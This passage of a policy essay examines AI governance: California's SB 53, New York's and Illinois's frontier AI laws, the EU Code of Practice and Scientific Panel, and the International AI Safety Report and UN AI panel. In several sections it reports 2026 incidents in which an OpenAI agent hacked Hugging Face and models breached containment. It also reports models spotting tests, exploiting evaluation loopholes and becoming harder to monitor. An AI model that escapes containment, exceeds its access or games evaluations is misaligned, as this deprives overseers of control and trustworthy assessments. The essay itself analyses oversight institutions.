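The group's influence on the content looks weakest where its advice was inconvenient. It favoured independent assessment and suggested protecting contractors, but legislators removed the audits and the protections for contractors. It also cautioned against general measures of company size, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build powerful models. Business groups quoted that warning when they asked Wiener to drop the revenue test, but he kept it. Both sides could cite the report, because the committee had presented the same test as a response to the group's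 doubts about computing power.

The group also did not resolve Newsom's original objection. He had vetoed SB 1047 for focusing on the most expensive models, then signed a law with the same computing threshold and an additional revenue test. The main difference was that SB 53 did not ban the release of dangerous models, create an oversight board or add new liability for harm. The group's principles had not called for any of these provisions, which made it easier for Wiener to leave them out.

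The group therefore probably did more to get a bill signed than to decide what was in it. It gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill on frontier models a year after vetoing one, and rejecting a bill based on advice he had requested would have been awkward. Without the report, Wiener might have had to wait another year or accept an even weaker bill, though nobody can test that directly.

### New York and Illinois

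New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the California committee's July analysis, the RAISE Act also required independent audits, which were arguably the most significant difference between the two bills.

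Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), it will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both figures match SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

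Illinois went further than either state. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years before the date that California's legislators had considered realistic but later abandoned.

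Large developers generally offer the same models across the country, so the Illinois audits will probably examine systems that Californians also use. California may therefore get some of the verification its working group wanted through another state's law. But the group can claim little credit for this, because Illinois was, by the group's own account, already considering a bill with annual audits while the group was writing its report.

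## Experts who write and help enforce Europe's rules for general-purpose AI

California's working group had no formal role after delivering its report. Under the AI Act, the European Union has given outside experts two stronger roles. Thirteen led the writing of a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to comply with the law, and sixty sit on a Scientific Panel that can formally warn regulators about a particular model. Four people have done both.

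### A voluntary code with legal consequences

The Act describes the duties of model developers only in broad terms. For example, it requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests they should run or how much risk is acceptable. Legislators left those details to the Code of Practice.

The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs in autumn 2024. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, those who led the safety and security chapter described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it.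 Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Rishi Bommasani, whose name appears first on the California report, was a vice-chair for transparency.

Hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society took part. The chairs had received three rounds of feedback by the time they published the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March 2025. The European Commission then offered separate workshops to model developers and national governments, and the chairs planned others for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models. Participants could comment on the drafts but could not veto a passage, whereas a determined bloc could do so in the EU's 2018 expert group. This gave the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs considerable power over questions that legislators had left open.

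Most of the text concerned advanced models. The third draft had two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and sixteen for developers of models with systemic risk. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) lets developers rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with their duties on systemic risk, but a developer that does not sign must show some other way that it complies. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million,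 so most legal departments would take official guidance on compliance seriously.

Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing risks. Before a major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, a signatory lists the systemic risks the model might pose, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. The company then estimates how likely and severe each risk is and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until all the risks are acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The list became the most disputed part of the chapter because risks left off it don't go through the later steps.

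### Which risks developers must assess

The chairs changed the list several times.

| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination | Discrimination on the main list |
| Second draft | Selected risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight | Among "additional risks for consideration" |
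| Third draft | Four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control | Optional, in an appendix |
| Final Code | The same four | One of five types of risk to consider when looking for others |

The chairs had separated the main risks from others since the first draft, according to an essay in Tech Policy Press. In the third draft, they changed the label for the other risks from "additional" to "optional". By then large-scale discrimination was no longer on the main list, and a company could follow the Code without looking for it.

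Both sides could cite the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Rights groups could point out that legislators had explicitly named fundamental rights. Anyone who wanted a shorter list of risks could reply that weak models discriminate too, so discrimination is not specific to the most capable ones.

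The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, answered that reply in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), which cites research on how language models treat speakers of African American English. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. If some kinds of bias grow with a model's size, they are at least partly a product of the capabilities the Code addresses. One line of research cannot show that every kind of discrimination grows with model size, but it does undermine the case for a blanket exclusion.

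The drafters' main defence was that other rules already covered these risks. CDT quotes their view that the risks were "better addressed" by the Act's rules for AI systems or by the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms. This is partly right, because a company that trains a general-purpose model seldom knows which employer will use it to sort job applications, and the AI Act has separate rules for hiring systems. But an employer cannot retrain the model to remove a bias it acquired in training, so rules for employers do not replace rules for developers. The defence also became weaker when the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year, because those rules included some of the protections that the drafters had pointed to.

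In the final Code, the chairs gave the rights groups part of what they wanted. Developers must always assess the four main risks. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and put any they find through the same process.

Suppose tests show that a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience. The third draft of the Code would have let the developer ignore the result. The final version requires the developer to consider whether the result points to a systemic risk, but if it decides that the effect is too small to count, the Code requires nothing more. Developers therefore still have much more freedom to dismiss risks to rights than the risk of biological weapons, which they must assess before they can say it is small.

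Some of the four compulsory risks are near-term. Criminals already use AI for hacking, and a campaign that manipulated millions of voters would cause harm as soon as it began. The chairs had mainly separated risks to safety and security from risks to rights, a distinction similar to the one British ministers made in 2025 when they renamed their AI institute.

### Objections from rights groups and companies

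Organisations that had taken part in the drafting were among the strongest critics of the third draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the four working groups, warned that the requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It complained, among other things, that developers had to disclose little more than contact details, while information about data, models and governance was optional.

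CDT also published *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. The signatories objected that the draft made measures voluntary if they protected fundamental rights or addressed child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent. Such material and images are among the least speculative harms of generative AI. WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to defend human rights, wanted all companies to assess risk by a standard method instead of choosing their own. It argued that developers do not understand all the ways others will use their models. That is a good reason to make developers test more widely, but also a reason to regulate the companies that decide how the models are used.

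OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, but some companies thought it was too demanding. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts, including the copyright rules, were harmful to innovation. xAI, at least, found it easier to accept assessing the risk of catastrophe than to accept rules on copyright, which affect the cost of training every model.

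The signatories also agreed to have qualified outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, a duty that Californian legislators had removed from SB 53. The duty does not apply if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or if the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. These exceptions could prove broad, but the duty remained in some form despite industry opposition.

It is hard to tell from the drafts alone whether lobbying or expert opinion did more to shorten the main list, because both supported the change. Developers wanted fewer obligations. Several of the chairs and vice-chairs had worked on extreme risks for years and may have sincerely thought that companies would pay more attention to a short list. A shortage of ways to measure bias is a less likely reason, because researchers had been testing language models for bias well before they had tests for loss of control.

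### How the Commission chose the panel

The Scientific Panel's task is to help regulators apply these rules. The Commission accepted applications from June until 14 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It announced the sixty members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply and two months before it could enforce them.

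The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in at least one of eight areas. Most of the areas are technical, such as evaluation methods, the security of model weights, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. Discrimination is grouped with weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and fundamental rights assessments are listed under evaluation methods. The regulation that set up the panel calls for expertise in rights and equality only "as appropriate". The Commission could therefore have met its own criteria with very few specialists in rights or equality.

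Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. In the 2018 group, by contrast, industry held half the seats. Whether a contract could affect a member's independence is a matter of judgement, and the call for applications omits this condition. Someone who tests an unreleased model usually needs an agreement with the company that built it, so a total ban on contracts might exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience. Former employees of AI providers may serve, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, both used to work at OpenAI. Applicants had to declare their jobs, consultancy and research funding over the previous five years, and certain current investments. The Commission publishes these declarations.

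At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The European Commission's list includes people from all 27 member states. Eleven members, one fewer than the maximum of twelve, come from outside the EU and those three countries. They include two Americans, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher.

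Most members work at universities, and others come from independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. Their backgrounds are more varied than one might expect from the call's emphasis.

| Field | Some of the members |
|---|---|
| Testing and control of advanced models | Marius Hobbhahn, Adam Gleave, Hjalmar Wijk, Jacob Hilton |
| AI governance | Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, Charlotte Stix |
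| Cybersecurity | Vincent Lenders, Haralambos Mouratidis |
| Biological risks | Cassidy Nelson, Jassi Pannu |
| Law | Michèle Finck, Céline Castets-Renard, Maarten Herbosch |
| Ethics | Judith Simon, Raja Chatila |
| Misinformation | Walter Quattrociocchi |

Most of the best-known members work on AI safety or frontier governance. So does the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, although he also co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigns for strict enforcement of the rules on frontier models. According to the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh and four other experts on the panel are current or former members of one research centre there. Colleagues can easily share the same blind spots, and although the Commission limited the number of experts from each country, it set no limit for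 an institution or school of thought.

Four members had also helped lead the drafting of the Code: Bengio, Anderljung, Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know better than most people what the Code was meant to achieve, but they may also be slow to notice its faults, which matters if the panel has to advise on a danger that the Code handles badly.

### What a qualified alert can set in motion

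A qualified alert is the panel's strongest power. The procedure has five steps.

1. Members need a reason to suspect one of two things. A model may pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it may meet the conditions for a model with systemic risk although the Commission does not yet treat it as one. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law.
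2. They write down the relevant facts, their reasons and the developer's point of contact. They can do this on their own initiative and may include information they have gathered themselves.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which means 31 of the 60 members.
4. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete.
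5. The office either closes the alert or tells the AI Board, which represents the member states, that it plans to act. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. One panel member acts as rapporteur, with two others as contributors, to advise on these measures.

The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. The binding article is weaker, providing only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The AI Office does not have to give the panel a reason for closing an alert, although it must give reasons for refusing a request for information. It must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential material, but the publication rules do not mention alerts. Officials could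 therefore close a well-founded alert without anyone outside the Commission and the panel hearing about it.

Members also have little practical incentive to start an alert. The Commission pays them as rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office has requested. Preparing an alert on their own initiative is unpaid, and collecting the evidence and persuading thirty colleagues might take weeks.

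### How members can get information from a company

A good alert may depend on evidence that only the developer has. The panel cannot order a company to hand it over, but it can ask the Commission to do so. A request needs the support of one third of the members, or twenty people. That is fewer votes than an alert needs, but the other conditions for a request are stricter.

Only a member whom the Commission's staff have appointed as rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks can make the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office weighs the company's trade secrets and approves or refuses the request within two weeks. If it agrees and the company supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see them, and only for a limited time. The office can still deny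 them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

Companies have good reasons to want some of this protection. Details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and sixty people in about thirty-five countries are harder to protect against espionage than three. But most members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence behind it, either trusting the three who had seen it or relying on public information.

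The Commission can dismiss members who lose their independence or break confidentiality and, according to the call for applications, those who can no longer contribute effectively. Disagreeing with officials is not a ground for dismissal. The experts therefore have more security than American advisers had in January 2025, although the Commission decides whether to renew their two-year terms.

The regulators need outside help. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission had 36 staff in its evaluation unit days before its new powers took effect. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired contractors, including the testing organisation METR, to look for signs that models might evade human oversight. Contractors can do sustained technical work that part-time panel members cannot, but they answer the questions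 set in their contracts, while the panel can raise subjects that officials have overlooked.

### The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

The panel's first serious work concerned events that had already happened. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reports of other incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic followed. In late August, the Commission asked several AI companies how they were reducing risks, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

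On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen to discuss the loss-of-control incidents and two technical issues that could make such incidents harder to prevent: monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The EU's first expert group had reduced the subject of recursive self-improvement to a footnote seven years earlier.

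Virkkunen said that day that Europe was "well equipped" for such problems because the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of a model. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that a test inside its own laboratory is exempt. The Commission could answer that an agent is no longer inside the laboratory once it breaks into another organisation's computers. Its position would be stronger if the same model was already on sale in Europe or later went on sale there, because the developer would then have to account for what the incident revealed.

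After the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to the Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain how they had changed their safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel influenced an investigation without using its formal powers. This was quicker than collecting twenty supporters for its own request, but it worked because officials already wanted to question the companies.

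The members met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The Commission's account of the meeting, published two days later, mentions no alert or formal opinion. An alert would have added little at that stage, since alerts are meant to get the AI Office to look at a problem and the office was already looking. The power to issue them would matter more if the Commission were reluctant to confront a company or a foreign government, but even then the Commission would make the final decision.

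Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and others, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

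### The Advisory Forum and the division of labour

The Commission appointed a much larger body, the Advisory Forum, on the same day as the panel. Its 174 members include academics, campaigners and companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standards organisations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

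| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 independent experts | 174 people from academia, civil society and industry |
| Staff of AI companies | Excluded | Included |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI and systemic risk | The whole AI Act, including technical standards |
| Leadership | Chair and vice-chair whom the Commission appoints after the panel recommends them | Two co-chairs whom members elect, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views |
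| Power to issue a qualified alert | Yes | No |

The Forum's non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, part of the organisation that had objected to the Code's treatment of fundamental rights. The commercial co-chair, Catarina Santos Nunes, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. The Forum therefore gives critics of the Code an official role, but it has no formal way to start an investigation.

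The panel and the Forum seem to reproduce the split between AI safety and AI ethics. The panel has the technical specialists, covers loss of control and has a direct route to enforcement. The Forum has a much wider agenda, and its rights organisations sit alongside the companies they want to restrain. The Act's staggered timetable adds to the imbalance. For example, the Fundamental Rights Agency has been helping to design an assessment of effects on rights that certain users of high-risk systems will have to complete, but only from December 2027.

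In practice, the division between the two bodies is less clear. In November, Forum members could choose to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, and they heard about recent incidents and the automation of AI research. The panel has taken up manipulation and socio-technical risks, a term that could include discrimination. Panel members can also help national authorities supervise particular AI systems if the AI Office considers the request necessary and proportionate. The leaders of the two bodies have begun to discuss working together.

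The law also allows alerts about harms short of catastrophe. A general-purpose model that systematically disadvantaged an ethnic group across Europe could pose a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", just as a model that helped people make weapons could. Someone on the Forum with good evidence of such bias could pass it to the panel, whose members may use information they gather themselves. Thirty-one members would then have to agree that the bias warranted an alert.

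## How international scientific panels summarise disputed evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned, and the United Nations' panel of forty experts both assess the evidence on AI, but their mandates do not let them recommend policies. Nor can they ask regulators to act against a particular model, as the EU's Scientific Panel can. They can still influence policy through their choice of which dangers to cover and how to describe what is not yet known. Few governments have the staff to check those choices against the research.

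### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

Britain announced the report at the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who commissioned Bengio, expected the interim version to play a "substantial role" at the next summit, in Seoul, according to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*.

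Bengio had more control than a committee chair usually has. He was responsible for the final text, and Kahl (2026) notes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Bengio also had authority over its scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. He did not choose only people who share his fear of catastrophe. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists among its writers Kasirzadeh, who developed the idea of accumulative catastrophe. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical about catastrophic risk.

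Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries listed include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The nominees gave "technical feedback only", which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the draft. Governments and companies could object to a finding but could not veto it.

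The rules on disagreement are looser. *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a UK government notice about the project, states that the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and should work towards consensus. If differences remain, they can record dissenting views but do not have to. The chair makes the final decisions on the text, so he presumably also decides which dissents to record.

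### What the 2026 edition left out

The first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. In the second, Bengio and his team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio justified the change in his foreword by saying that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN's new panel, could examine the broader concerns. But the UN was only just appointing its panel then, and the panel published nothing until July.

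Even with the narrower scope, hypothetical catastrophes take up less than a third of the report's roughly 51 pages on particular risks. Loss of control has the longest section, at eight pages, and biological and chemical risks have seven. The other 36 pages cover subjects where some harm has already occurred or where researchers are looking for early signs of it, such as fraud, cyberattacks, unreliable outputs and effects on jobs.

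The edition has no separate section on discrimination or privacy. In this respect it resembles Britain's 2025 remit for its AI Security Institute and the main list of risks in the EU's Code of Practice. All three retain crime and security but give most questions of rights less prominence or leave them to another body.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote that they aimed to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The dilemma arises because AI improves faster than evidence about its risks emerges. California's working group had also started from this dilemma.

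A good summary of the evidence may not settle whether to adopt a rule. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If competent experts give estimates between 0.1% and 10%, an accurate summary of their views will support both sides. Waiting a year helps only if research narrows the range by then and the rule would still work.

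One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance on what to do if certain evidence appears. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to such "if-then" commitments, which companies can tie to thresholds of dangerous capability. A company might promise, for example, to add safeguards if tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. This avoids the expense of the safeguards until there is evidence that they are needed.

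The weak point is testing. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The "if" condition might then never be recorded as met, even though the danger was real.

### How the UN set up its panel

An advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the UN panel in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which also called for a global dialogue on AI governance. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's forty places. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the forty people Guterres had recommended.

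Members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. On 3 March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio later also joined the EU's Scientific Panel. Ressa is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who campaigns for press freedom and reliable information.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI had less than four months to write its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and did so in more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, called the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already covered the same issues.

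The members divided their findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

### What each report covers

The UN report is broader and shorter than the Safety Report, and it has much more on benefits.

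| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, privacy, environment | No section of their own | Covered in several domains |
| Scams and sexual images made without consent | 5 pages | Covered, with particular attention to women and children |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 pages | A major theme |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | Covered, with a case study of Anthropic's Mythos |
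| Biological and chemical risks | 7 pages | Brief, and listed as a gap in the evidence |
| Loss of control | 8 pages | Covered mainly in passages on AI agents |
| Jobs | 5 pages | Covered under the economy |
| Military uses | Not a separate risk | Excluded by the General Assembly |

Critics still thought the UN panel had its priorities wrong. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote that the members had emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth. Virginia Dignum was reportedly one of the two people who threatened to leave the EU's expert group in 2019 if its passage on long-term risks stayed in. She also served on the UN body that proposed the panel.

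The complaint that present harms get thin treatment is hard to reconcile with the contents. Two of the seven domains deal mainly with rights, democracy, culture and children, and none deals mainly with catastrophe. The members gave specific figures for present harms, including an estimate that people had manipulated images of 1.2 million children in eleven countries into sexualised deepfakes.

The critics have a stronger case about the prominence given to catastrophic risks. In the executive summary, the members warned of "catastrophic outcomes", and Bengio stressed catastrophic harm when the report came out. Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had explained how the panel chose and ranked its subjects. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of prominent members. This applies to Ressa as well as Bengio, since the long passages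 on disinformation match her concerns as closely as those on loss of control match his.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who develop and train them. Gebru and colleagues had made much the same objection in 2023 to the phrase "powerful digital minds". The panel's definition does omit developers, but its members also reported that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and made many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

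In July the panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for shorter thematic briefs. But after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face that summer, it instead devoted its first brief, published on 21 September as an unedited advance version, to loss of control. The brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. The Council on Foreign Relations had noted in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

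### How the UN panel words disagreement

The General Assembly asked for science, and the panel says its task is to document both consensus and disagreement. The members described their July report as a "broad consensus" and added that no member was expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues thought this obscured the disputes that readers most need to see. Their criticism is right about some parts of the report but not others.

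The passage on economic growth handles disagreement well. Cautious estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The members then cited a large survey that asked economists, AI researchers and forecasters what they expected under different rates of AI progress. Most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same rate, so the dispute is largely about how economies absorb AI, and finance ministries need to study that question.

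On jobs, the panel drew a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. It compared a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with Danish data that showed almost no effect. It concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the panel gave no age limit for the Danish data, so the difference could come partly from which workers the researchers studied.

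The wording on elections is inconsistent. In one passage, the members wrote that deepfakes had heavily influenced elections in documented cases. Fifteen pages later, in a box on the same subject, they acknowledged that some experts dispute whether AI interfered in the recent examples. An official who read only the first passage would think the question was settled.

The two reports also differ in how they describe the future. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The UN panel wrote that the field was advancing towards networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems", but gave no probability or date for this. The climate panel defines terms such as "likely" numerically, as a probability of at least 66% in that case. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt similar calibrated language.

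Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because their assessments may not be independent. The UN panel cited the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, weaknesses in AI governance and several other points. Bengio was also a leader of both reports, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the Safety Report.

### Independence from governments

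The usual model for a global scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help define its questions and review its drafts, and they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Governments have much less control over the two AI reports.

| | Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
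| Governments' role | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members | Help set questions, review drafts, approve the summary |
| Time needed | About a year between full editions | A report every year, the first in under four months | Six to seven years per cycle |
| Main advantage | Fast, with one person clearly responsible | Fast, with members from every region | Governments have accepted the summary themselves |
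| Main drawback | Depends heavily on the chair | Governments can easily disown the findings | Slow, and governments can weaken the wording |

There is a strong case for producing AI reports quickly, because a report that took six years would describe systems that nobody used any more. But when governments approve a report line by line, they cannot easily claim later that the scientists were biased. No government has agreed to anything in the UN panel's report.

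Countries disagreed about government influence when they negotiated the panel. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knew the dispute from one side. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure. In the climate panel, a plenary of all member governments sets such rules.

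Tucker and colleagues asked whether states filter what the panel publishes. The UN says the findings are not subject to its review or approval, and the members say they had full discretion over the content. Governments can still exert pressure in other ways, since they appoint the members and help to pay for the work. The panel has also said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

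The panel may find it harder to stay independent of the UN itself. Oweke reports that UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance, which is a sensible safeguard.

Even so, the members wrote in July that the global AI fund Guterres had proposed "may help" poorer countries, and that a UN platform was a "promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both may be good ideas, but Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* argued that the fund would probably not do enough, because a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models.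 A panel that only summarises evidence would have reported that objection too.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that working groups report twice a year and publish preliminary drafts. Outsiders could then have exposed such gaps earlier by objecting before the whole panel agreed on a text.

### Employers, donors and overlapping roles

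The Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the UN panel's forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named two people with such jobs, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The EU bars AI providers' staff from its Scientific Panel.

The four company employees on the panel can be outvoted by the other 36 members, and they may know things about current systems that academics do not. The whole panel's dependence on companies for evidence is a bigger problem, and replacing those four members would not change it. The members warned that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, but many of the panel's own claims about AI's abilities came from developers or organisations close to them, as Tucker and colleagues pointed out.

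The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. It assessed these declarations before it nominated anyone and, where necessary, agreed on remedies, including recusal from discussions. Kahl, a commentator otherwise critical of how institutions handle such interests, praises the process. But the July report included no members' declarations, whereas the European Commission publishes those of its panel. Without the declarations, an outsider cannot judge whether a Google employee should have stayed out of a discussion about Google's models.

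The panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It did not disclose amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture, but they wanted an itemised account.

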